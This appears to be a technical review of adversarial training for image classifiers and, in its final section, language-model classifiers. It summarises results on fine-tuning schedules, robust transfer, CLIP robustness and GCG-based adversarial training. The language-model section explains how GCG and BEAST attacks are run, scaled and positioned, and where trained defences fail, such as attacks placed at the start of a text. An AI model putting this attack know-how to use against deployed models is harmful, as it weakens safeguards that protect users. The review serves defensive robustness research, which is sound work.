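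On ImageNet, the best evidence supports starting adversarial training from an ordinary trained network more strongly than it supports keeping that training short. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained models for 50 adversarial passes through the data, with perturbations of up to 4/255, starting from either random parameters or an ordinary trained network. For ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, starting from the trained network raised clean accuracy from 64.0% to 69.4% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.1% to 41.6%. Across all six designs they tried, it added between 4.5 and 9.9 points of robust accuracy.

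Training for more than 50 passes brought further gains. With heavier random alterations of the training images, such as blending two photographs, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% after 50 passes and 48.6% after 300. A small vision transformer gained 4.8 points from the longer training. Singh and colleagues remark that earlier attempts at short fine-tuning had not matched full adversarial training.

They also found no further benefit from starting with a network trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. This seems to conflict with the 7.5 points that Jeddi and colleagues gained from a better starting network. But that case involved far more extra images and a much shorter adversarial phase, so the final result may have depended more on the starting point. Neither paper tests this explanation.

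### Delaying the attacks within a single run

A developer who has to train from the beginning can combine the two phases. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) first tested whether the early adversarial examples in a full run are worth making. They tested a finished, adversarially trained network on examples computed against its own earlier versions. It classified those from the early passes almost as accurately as clean images, so computing them had achieved little.

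Their method, delayed adversarial training, uses clean images until the training loss stops falling much, then attacks every image for the rest of the run. The switch happens automatically when the loss on one pass is within a set percentage of its average over the previous few passes. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 and 155 passes, the results were:

| Training | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (10-step PGD, 8/255) |
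|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks throughout | 14.7 hours | 86.8% | 48.5% |
| Delayed attacks | 7.8 hours | 87.9% | 49.7% |
| Attacks throughout, early stopping | 10.9 hours | 87.1% | 49.2% |
| Delayed attacks, early stopping | 4.1 hours | 87.9% | 53.6% |

These times cover the whole run, so they are fairer than those of Jeddi and colleagues. They imply that the attacks began after about 85 of the 155 passes. When Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the length of both kinds of run, the saving fell from 47% to 28%.

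The higher robust accuracy is less dependable than the saving in time. With early stopping, the delay lowered a ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 0.7 points, and on CIFAR-100 it made no difference. The stopping rule also used the loss on the test images, which can make a result look slightly better than it would on new data. All the tests used PGD, the same attack used in training.

Gupta and colleagues found that runs that switched to adversarial training after the learning rate had dropped ended with lower clean and robust accuracy. They concluded that a fully trained ordinary network is a poor starting point for adversarial training, which contradicts Jeddi and colleagues, who started with such a network.

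The learning rate probably explains the difference. In the latest switch that Gupta and colleagues tried, after pass 120, the rate was already a hundredth of its starting value and never rose again, so the network's updates were too small for it to adapt to attacked images. Jeddi and colleagues raised the rate again during fine-tuning. Suzuki and colleagues also started from a fully trained network and restarted at a rate 25 times higher than the one at which ordinary training had ended. A fully trained model can therefore be a good starting point, but the developer has to raise the learning rate again.

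### Attacks can prevent a network from learning a new task

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it for a more specific task, such as recognising types of aircraft. They replace the final layer with a new one that starts with random parameters, then train the whole network on the new images. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tried to add robustness at the same time. They used six ordinary pre-trained networks and five small datasets, covering birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and everyday objects, and trained for 50 passes over the data with 7-step attacks.

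Adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed epsilon, the usual practice, greatly reduced clean accuracy. In the first comparison, which covered two of the networks, even an epsilon of 1/255 could lower it by up to 14% relative to fine-tuning without attacks, and at 4/255 the smallest drop on any dataset was 10%. In the worst cases the network learned almost nothing, as when SWIN, a vision transformer, ended with a clean accuracy of 7.7% on the 100 types of aircraft.

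The problem appeared early in training. Without attacks, accuracy on the new task began rising from the first pass. With attacks of size 4/255, it didn't exceed 5% until about pass 10 on the everyday objects, pass 25 on the cars and after pass 30 on the aircraft. Longer delays correlated with lower final accuracy at above 90%.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the attacks distort the features the network needs for the new task before it has learned to use them. In the SWIN run on cars, the loss on clean images stayed almost equal to the loss on attacked ones for the first 20 passes. One would expect this if the network's output hardly depended on the image, because altering the image would then have little effect on the loss.

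### Starting at zero perturbation and raising it

Their remedy, epsilon scheduling, teaches the task first and adds the attacks gradually. On pass $t$, the training epsilon is

$$\epsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\[4pt] \epsilon_{\text{target}} \cdot \dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\[4pt] \epsilon_{\text{target}} & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

They set $T_1$ to 12 and $T_2$ to 37. With a target of 4/255, the network trains on clean images for the first 12 passes, then on attacks that grow to 1.6/255 by pass 22 and reach full strength at pass 37. They took these numbers from SWIN on the aircraft, the most severe case. SWIN needed 11 passes to reach 90% of its final accuracy without attacks, and the average delay under a fixed epsilon was about 37 passes.

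The robust accuracies below come from a 10-step attack, APGD, which adjusts its own step size:

| Network and task | Epsilon | Fixed: clean | Fixed: robust | Schedule: clean | Schedule: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIN, aircraft | 4/255 | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| SWIN, aircraft | 8/255 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 69.2% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 4/255 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 74.1% |
| SWIN, everyday objects | 4/255 | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
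| ResNet-50, everyday objects | 4/255 | 67.5% | 40.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| ConvNeXt, dogs | 4/255 | 68.9% | 31.6% | 78.4% | 26.3% |

AutoAttack changed the scheduled results very little. SWIN's robust accuracy on the aircraft at 4/255 went from 32.0% to 31.4%.

The schedule makes fine-tuning work in cases where a fixed epsilon fails. When a fixed epsilon already works, the schedule tends to raise clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, as it did for the ResNet-50 and for ConvNeXt on the dogs. At 4/255, it lowered robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset. At 8/255, where a fixed epsilon usually fails, it did so in only 3 of 30, once by 0.03 points.

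The order of the attacks matters more than their average size. For comparison, Ngnawé and colleagues drew a random epsilon between zero and the target on each pass, which averages half the target, the same as the schedule over 50 passes. With random sizes, some large attacks came before the network had learned the task, and SWIN reached only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy on the aircraft at 4/255.

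They also varied $T_1$ and $T_2$ for SWIN on the cars, with a target of 4/255:

| Attacks start at pass ($T_1$) | Full epsilon from pass ($T_2$) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 78.4% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

Jumping from zero to the full epsilon at either pass 12 or pass 25 destroyed what the network had learned, and it did not recover in the remaining passes. Raising epsilon too slowly leaves little or no time for training at full strength, which keeps clean accuracy high but reduces robust accuracy. The standard schedule, which starts raising epsilon at pass 12 and reaches the full value at pass 37, is slower than this task needs. Starting at pass 5 and finishing at pass 25 raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points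 and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

A developer who doesn't want to choose $T_1$ by hand can start raising epsilon when clean accuracy on held-out images stops improving. An automatic version of this rule, which raises epsilon until the last pass, gave SWIN 73.3% clean and 29.4% robust accuracy on the aircraft images, close to the results of the standard schedule.

### Expected robustness

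Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge these networks by expected robustness, the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero up to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\text{target}}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\text{target}}} \text{Acc}(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

Here $\text{Acc}(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy under attacks of size $\epsilon$. In practice they measure it at steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. Suppose a network scores 80%, 70%, 58%, 46% and 36% at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4/255. The two end points count half, so its expected robustness is (40 + 70 + 58 + 46 + 18) / 4 = 58%. A second network that scores 80%, 76%, 68%, 54% and 36% has the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy at 4/255, the two numbers usually reported, but its expected robustness is 64%.

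The schedule gave higher expected robustness than a fixed epsilon in all 60 comparisons, including those where it lowered robust accuracy. For ConvNeXt on the dog dataset, it lowered robust accuracy by 5.3 points but raised expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2%.

Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the attacker. Ngnawé and colleagues describe the measure as a more realistic threat model, because real inputs may or may not be attacked. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by 4 levels has no reason to pick a smaller limit at random. If every picture is either clean or attacked at full strength, the scheduled ConvNeXt gives more correct answers than the fixed version as long as fewer than about 64% of the pictures are attacked. The schedule is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects few attacks, but robust accuracy at the full epsilon, where the fixed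 version of this network did better, matters more to one who is worried about a single determined attacker.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is whether the task is new. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, fine-tuning used the same classes as ordinary training, so every layer, including the last, was already useful when adversarial training began. Ngnawé and colleagues instead gave each network an untrained final layer and trained the network to recognise new classes under attack.

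Perturbation size alone can't explain the contrast. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ConvNeXt on ImageNet at 4/255 and got 69.4% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy. A larger ConvNeXt with a fixed epsilon of 4/255 got 7.6% clean and 4.5% robust accuracy on the aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues also ran their own procedure on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that the networks already knew. With a fixed epsilon of 4/255, SWIN reached 97.15% clean and 85.07% robust accuracy, and the schedule added less than 2 points to either. But Imagenette is also easy, because its ten classes look very different from one another. SWIN coped fairly well with the everyday objects too, although they were a new task for the networks, so difficulty matters as well as novelty.

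Larger perturbations make both problems worse. With a fixed epsilon, SWIN's clean accuracy on the cars was 60.2% at 4/255 and 13.2% at 8/255. The same epsilon also allows a stronger attack on a larger image, and the photographs in these experiments had 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Success at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is therefore no reason to expect success at 8/255 on photographs this large. Jeddi and colleagues got their good ImageNet result at only 2/255.

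When the network has already been trained on the task, 10 or 20 passes of adversarial fine-tuning are enough for useful robustness, and more passes risk overfitting on a small dataset. On a new and difficult task, the network might not learn anything in 10 passes at a fixed epsilon. Passes are also a poor unit for comparing the experiments, because a pass through a small dataset contains far fewer updates than a pass through ImageNet.

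Starting the attacks at full strength worked for Gupta and colleagues but failed for Ngnawé and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has small images and ten classes, and their network had about 70 passes left to recover. Ngnawé and colleagues used 196 kinds of car, fewer passes and a network that had only just learned to tell the cars apart. A low initial learning rate doesn't remove the problem on a new task, since the fixed-epsilon runs that failed also began with one. Raising epsilon gradually is the safer choice whenever the final layer is new.

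### The order of steps and the signs of failure

1. Measure the ordinary model's clean accuracy and attack it at the intended epsilon. Its robust accuracy should be close to zero. If it is much higher, the attack is probably faulty, and training with it would be a waste.
2. If the task is new, fine-tune on clean images until held-out accuracy levels off. Low accuracy at this stage means that the starting network or the settings are unsuitable, and adding attacks won't help.
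3. Begin the adversarial phase with a low learning rate and raise it over the first few passes. If clean accuracy stays high but robust accuracy barely moves, the learning rate is probably too low.
4. For a familiar task, try the full epsilon from the start. For a new one, raise it from zero over several passes. A sudden fall in clean accuracy towards chance means that epsilon rose too fast. Return to the last good version and raise it more slowly, because waiting for the network to recover may not work.
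5. Keep training at the full epsilon for a while. If robust accuracy on held-out images is still rising on the last pass, the phase was too short.
6. Lower the learning rate quickly and use early stopping. If robust accuracy rises on the training images while it falls on held-out ones, the network is overfitting.
7. Run AutoAttack on the version that was kept. A score far below the PGD result means that the network has learned to resist the training attack more than attacks in general.

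## Briefly fine-tuning a model that is already robust

A network that already resists one kind of attack can learn to resist several more in one to three passes through its training data. It is also usually a better starting point for a new task than an ordinary network. In both cases, the brief fine-tuning builds on a long adversarial training run, so the new adversarial data are only a small part of the total.

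### Covering three norms in three passes

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, mostly started with networks trained against L-infinity attacks and fine-tuned them to resist L1 and L2 attacks as well. Their method, E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), runs either an L1 or an L-infinity attack on each batch, so a pass takes about as long as training against a single norm. It picks the norm at random but favours the one the network currently handles worse:

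$$P(L_p) = \frac{e_p}{e_1 + e_\infty}, \qquad p \in \{1, \infty\}$$

Here $e_p$ is the network's average error rate under $L_p$ attacks so far in the current pass. If the network gets 90% of images wrong under L1 attacks and 50% wrong under L-infinity attacks, about 64% of batches will use L1.

E-AT doesn't need to train on L2 attacks. The reasoning holds exactly for linear classifiers, where a weighted average of an L1 change and an L-infinity change shifts the score by the same weighted average of the two shifts. If neither change can flip the answer alone, no average of them can. With the CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, these averages include every L2 change up to about $\sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61$, which is more than the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but leaving out L2 attacks seems to work for them too. A ResNet-18 trained with E-AT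 from the start scored 66.4% under L2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for one trained only on L2 attacks.

In the table below, the last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks. The ImageNet limits are 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

| Network and training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: L-infinity only | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
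| The same, after 3 passes of E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: full E-AT training | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10: L-infinity only | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| The same, after 3 passes of E-AT | 91.6% | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet: L-infinity only | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
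| The same, after 1 pass of E-AT | 68.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |

Three passes made the ResNet-18 almost as robust to the three attacks combined as 80 passes of E-AT from random parameters. Tramèr and Boneh's method of training on the worst attacked version of each image gave the best full-length result, 44.0%, but took almost three times as long per pass. (Maini and colleagues had reported 47.0% for their own method, but Croce and Hein's stronger attacks reduced that to 41.4%.)

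At the reported speeds, the three passes take about 8 minutes on one GPU, while full E-AT training takes about 3.6 hours. But training the L-infinity network takes about 3.4 hours, so a developer who doesn't already have one saves almost no time.

Fine-tuning a robust model against a new attack removes some of its protection against the original one. The large WideResNet gained 50 points against L1 attacks and lost 11 against L-infinity attacks. When Croce and Hein instead fine-tuned it on L1 attacks alone, three passes raised its L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2% but lowered its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%. A developer who still cares about the original attack therefore has to include it in the fine-tuning.

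Using both norms matters more than favouring the weaker one. For the L-infinity ResNet-18, choosing between the two attacks with equal probability gave the same combined accuracy as favouring the weaker norm, 42.2%. When the starting network resisted L1 attacks instead, favouring the weaker norm added only 0.7 points.

### The same fine-tuning from an ordinary network

As a control, Croce and Hein gave an ordinary ResNet-18 the same fine-tuning. It started with 94.4% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack.

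| Passes of E-AT | Ordinary start: clean | Ordinary start: all three attacks | Robust start: clean | Robust start: all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.6% | 29.8% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 33.4% | 83.0% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 36.9% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| 15 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 84.6% | 43.2% |

Even after 15 passes, the network that began as an ordinary one was 3.2 points less robust than the other and had lost 18.4 points of clean accuracy. Much of that loss comes from the training goal, since full E-AT training also reaches only 81.9% clean accuracy. Starting from an ordinary network accounts for the remaining 6 points or so.

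This result looks worse than those of Suzuki and colleagues, who kept a clean accuracy of 84.08% after fine-tuning an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 passes, but they trained against a single norm, which is an easier task. Croce and Hein also started at their highest learning rate and lowered it from there, whereas Jeddi and colleagues started with a low one. A lower initial rate might have narrowed the gap, but the control doesn't test that.

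### Why robust features carry over to a new task

Fine-tuning for a new task replaces a classifier's final layer but keeps its feature extractor, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers. If $\phi(x)$ is the extractor's output for image $x$ and $w$ holds the final layer's weights for one class, an attack $\delta$ can shift that class's score by at most

$$\big|w \cdot \big(\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\big)\big| \;\le\; \|w\| \, \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|$$

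Adversarial training has already limited how far a small attack can move a robust network's features, at least for images like those it trained on. A new final layer with moderate weights will then be fairly robust too, and fine-tuning only has to adapt the features to the new classes. In an ordinary network, a small attack can move the features a long way. No final layer can fully correct for that, so training has to change the feature extractor.

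Early experiments supported this idea. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) found that adversarial training on ImageNet before adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR raised robust accuracy by about 10 points over earlier results. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2020) showed that a robust network could keep much of its robustness when fine-tuned on clean images, if training penalised changes to its features. Its tests used small datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Losch and colleagues later relied on the same effect when they retrained only the final layer, without attacks.

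In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared three starting points for a ResNet-50 on harder tasks, fine-tuning each network with 10-step PGD at 8/255 for 60 passes through the data. The datasets for these tasks are small, so 60 passes through the 12,000 dog pictures involve fewer attacked images than one pass through ImageNet.

| Task | Random start: clean / robust | Ordinary ImageNet start: clean / robust | Robust ImageNet start: clean / robust |
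|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 49.0% / 31.8% | 64.7% / 39.9% | 75.9% / 48.4% |
| 200 kinds of bird | 12.4% / 3.7% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 65.7% / 26.6% |
| 120 breeds of dog | 7.3% / 3.6% | 42.0% / 13.3% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

Starting from a robust model instead of an ordinary one raised robust accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and clean accuracy by even more. The robust accuracies were measured with the same PGD attack used in training. On the dog images, the model that started robust had 19.8% accuracy against PGD and 12.3% against AutoAttack.

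### Keeping the robustness during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage robust features while it adapts them, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit this. Liu and colleagues found that two of these, penalising changes to the features and mixing in pre-training data, didn't improve robust accuracy when the fine-tuning itself was adversarial. They suggest that both keep the network too close to its starting point.

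The paper's own method, TWINS, preserves only the statistics in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using its mean and standard deviation. It runs two copies of the network that share all their other parameters. The first copy keeps the means and standard deviations from robust pre-training, while the second calculates them from the current batch. Each copy processes half of the attacked images, and both losses update the shared parameters. After training, the developer keeps only the second copy, which has adapted to the new data.

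Compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning, TWINS raised clean accuracy by 2.18 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.21 points, averaged over five datasets. The largest gain in robust accuracy was on CIFAR-100, from 23.47% to 26.73%, but robust accuracy fell slightly on two datasets. Part of the benefit comes from steadier training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 2.43 points between the best pass and the last with plain fine-tuning, but by only 0.83 points with TWINS.

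*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) addresses a conflict in many fine-tuning methods that train on clean and attacked images together, where the two losses can push the extractor's parameters in different directions. It adds a small side branch to the extractor, with less than 5% as many parameters. The loss on clean images updates the branch and the final layer, leaving the extractor to learn from attacked images. Another loss term trains the main network to match its output on an attacked image to the branch's output on the clean one. The developer discards the branch after training, so the finished network is no larger. AutoLoRa also adjusts the learning rate and the loss weights automatically.

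Across six datasets and two sizes of network, AutoLoRa's accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.27 and 3.03 points higher than that of TWINS. Its clean accuracy was lower in 9 of the 12 comparisons, usually by about a point. Xu and colleagues chose the best version of each network using accuracy on the test images, so all the robust accuracies they report are probably slightly too high.

An untrained final layer can send misleading updates back into the extractor. Robust linear initialisation (RoLI), the algorithm in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023), addresses this by first freezing the extractor and training only the final layer on attacked images. It then fine-tunes the network adversarially, using the trained final layer as its starting point.

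According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), RoLI improved robustness on the dog pictures by an average of 23.64% at 4/255 and 11.70% at 8/255 over standard full fine-tuning. That is a much larger gain than the other two methods achieved, although the baselines differ. The drawback is that RoLI adds a second adversarial phase, and each PGD step has to compute gradients through the whole network even when the extractor is frozen. The same experiments showed no significant difference between FGSM and PGD for the first stage, so a developer can use FGSM, the one-step attack, there.

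### Is robust pre-training indispensable?

Robust pre-training helped a great deal in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They call it "indispensable to downstream robustness", but their ordinary ResNet-50 still reached 39.9% robust accuracy on the everyday objects without it. The evidence that robust pre-training is necessary is stronger for RoLI. Ngnawé and colleagues note that its developers found that training a final layer adversarially on top of an ordinary extractor fails badly, which is consistent with the inequality above. This rules out an ordinary start for RoLI, but not for other methods.

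Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 that had ordinary rather than robust pre-training, using perturbations of up to 8/255 and 10-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning gave 13.33% robust accuracy, TWINS 26.24% and AutoLoRa 27.21%. AutoLoRa's result was only 5.5 points below what it reached from a robust network. The starting network mattered far more on a texture dataset with 2,760 training images, where AutoLoRa reached 9.63% from the ordinary network and 27.34% from the robust one. Developers with few images therefore probably have the most to gain from robust pre-training.

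The pre-training attacks don't have to be as strong as the final ones. When the texture network's pre-training used attacks of only 1/255, AutoLoRa reached 24.41%, gaining most of the available improvement.

Ngnawé and colleagues argue directly against the claim. They compared ordinary and robust networks, using a fixed epsilon and their schedule that raises it gradually. These are the clean and robust accuracies for ConvNeXt at 4/255:

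| Task | Ordinary start, fixed epsilon | Ordinary start, schedule | Robust start, fixed epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| Cars | 69.6% / 43.2% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Everyday objects | 83.3% / 61.5% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 85.2% / 67.1% |

The schedule removes the ordinary network's disadvantage in clean accuracy but not in robust accuracy, where it still trails by 24 points on the aircraft. Calling a robust starting network "indispensable" is therefore too strong, but a developer who wants the highest robust accuracy should look for one first. They should also attack it at full strength from the beginning, because on the aircraft the schedule lowered the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 62.0% to 49.7% and raised its clean accuracy by only 1.9 points.

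There was an exception on the cars, where a ConvNeXt from the CLIP family with no adversarial pre-training reached 74.1% robust accuracy with the schedule, 5.7 points more than the robust ConvNeXt with a fixed epsilon. This shows that good ordinary features can sometimes make up for the lack of robust ones, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robustness because the two networks had different pre-training.

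### Short adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

CLIP models learn to match pictures with their captions. They can sort pictures into classes they weren't trained on by comparing each picture with a written description of each class. Many systems that answer questions about images also use CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, so a more robust encoder can protect several applications at once.

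*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduced TeCoA, a method that attacks ImageNet pictures and trains the image encoder to keep matching each one with the text for its class. Fine-tuning on ImageNet alone also made the encoder more robust on other datasets.

FARE, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) in *Robust CLIP*, doesn't need labels. It trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give an attacked picture nearly the same output as the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean one:

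$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

This fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, with an epsilon of 2/255 or 4/255. The new encoder's outputs stay close to those of the old one, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

CLIP's encoder is an ordinary model, so FARE has to make its features robust from scratch. But the encoder already produces FARE's target outputs on clean pictures, and FARE has no randomly initialised final layer to train. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on the dog breeds without those advantages. It reached only 7.9% clean and 3.3% robust accuracy at a fixed epsilon of 4/255, compared with 63.2% and 20.9% under their schedule.

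## Small amounts of adversarial training in language models

In several experiments, language models learned to resist a particular attack after training on about a thousand attacked texts or fewer. They probably needed so few because pre-training had already taught them to understand text, and because the new task was simple, either choosing between two labels or refusing. The protection usually extends to requests not in the training data, but less reliably to other kinds of attack.

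### A thousand attacked texts

The most detailed evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who turned language models into classifiers and trained them against GCG. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion. The six tasks were recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and deciding which of two words was longer. The researchers also attacked Qwen models that write free answers but didn't train those models against the attacks, so the results below apply to classifiers and not directly to chatbots.

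Each round adds 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and then trains the model on 1,000 pooled and clean texts. Attacked texts can make up at most 80% of these, so the mixture changes over the first few rounds:

| Round | Attacked texts in the pool | Attacked texts used | Clean texts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
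| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Those rounds used 5,000 training texts, a twelfth of the 60,000 used to train the model on the task originally (three passes through 20,000 examples). Of the 5,000, 2,800 were attacked texts, drawn with repeats from at most 1,000 different ones. Further rounds brought the success rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or rose.

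From the fifth round, the pool holds more attacked texts than the model can use, so the developer has to choose among them. Howe and colleagues ranked the texts from newest to oldest and from highest to lowest model loss, then averaged each text's two ranks. A text 140 places below another was half as likely to be chosen. This favours attacks that still work but keeps some older ones in training.

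They also strengthened the attack as training went on, raising the number of GCG search steps from 8 to 64. With a fixed number of steps, the attack soon found few mistakes, so the model would have learned little from the new examples.

### How much protection a little computation buys

Howe and colleagues also measured the computation used for adversarial training, including the search for attacks, as a share of that used for pre-training. Pre-training the Pythia models used about 300 billion tokens, so at 0.001%, adversarial training takes as much computation as training on about 3 million more tokens.

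This small amount of adversarial training reduced the success rate of an attack on Pythia models in the spam task from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used 0.0001% of pre-training computation on each email.

The attacker in this test is well equipped, with a budget for a single email that is a tenth of the developer's budget for all adversarial training. But the developer has to protect the model against every email it receives, because an attacker may need only one success.

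### Larger models need fewer examples but more computation

Making a model larger doesn't reliably protect it without adversarial training. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

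Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked texts, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation overall, because processing each text takes more computation as the number of parameters grows. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the reduction in rounds was far too small to offset that.

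The training schedule may exaggerate how much better large models learn from each example. Howe and colleagues planned 5 rounds for the largest models and 60 for the smallest, so that each size would use a similar amount of computation. They raised the number of search steps evenly over the planned rounds, so by the fifth round the largest models were training on attacks with more than 50 search steps, while the smallest were training on attacks with about 12. The large models therefore had stronger attacks to learn from, as well as more parameters.

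Large and small models also improved at similar rates during adversarial training, so a large model that started out more robust kept its lead but didn't extend it.

### Which other attacks the training covered

The training attack always placed ten tokens at the end of the text. Howe and colleagues then tested the models against attacks that differed from this in strength, method or position:

| Test attack | How it differs from the training attack | Result |
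|---|---|---|
| GCG with 128 search steps | Twice as many steps as the strongest attack in training | Models of every size resisted it better than before |
| BEAST | A different and weaker search, also placed at the end | Models of every size resisted it better than before |
| GCG placed 90% of the way through the text | Same search, slightly different position | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
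| GCG placed at the beginning | Same search, very different position | No size of model resisted it reliably |

BEAST builds a string one token at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step. Howe and colleagues used weaker settings than BEAST's inventors had used for jailbreaks, so the BEAST result is less impressive than it sounds. The result for attacks at the beginning comes from only one training run per model.

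The failure against attacks at the beginning of a text suggests that the models had partly learned to treat odd strings near the end as signs of an attack. A developer could probably reduce the problem by varying the attack's position during training. However, attacks at the beginning take much more computation, because the model has to reprocess the whole text after each change. When only the last few tokens change, it can reuse its calculations for everything before them.

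Training on a weak attack was a poor substitute for training on a strong one. When Howe and colleagues trained models with strings of ten random tokens, the success rate of GCG against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited less. The researchers suspect that small models learned a simple rule, such as ignoring an unexpected string at the end of the input, that was less useful to large models.

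### What happens when both sides double their computation

More computation helps the attacker as well as the developer. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs, per text, to reach a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model form a roughly straight line, which corresponds to

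$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

Here $A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training, and $c$ and $s$ are constants for that model. In every case, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.7, for example, an attacker could offset a doubling of adversarial training by using $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, times as much computation. An attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed more often than before. The developer fared even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

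For each model studied, the attacker had the advantage when both sides doubled their computation. Larger models shifted the balance in the developer's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's much larger chatbots.

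### Perturbing embeddings instead of searching for text

Most of the computation in this kind of training goes into searching for attacked texts. In Howe and colleagues' settings, each GCG step computes one gradient and then tries 128 candidate strings. A common estimate is that a model uses 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and 4 more to compute gradients. A GCG step then takes 6 + 128 × 2 = 262 operations per parameter per token, while one gradient step on the embeddings takes 6. On this estimate, a 64-step GCG attack takes about 280 times as much computation as a 10-step attack on the embeddings, before any savings from reusing calculations.

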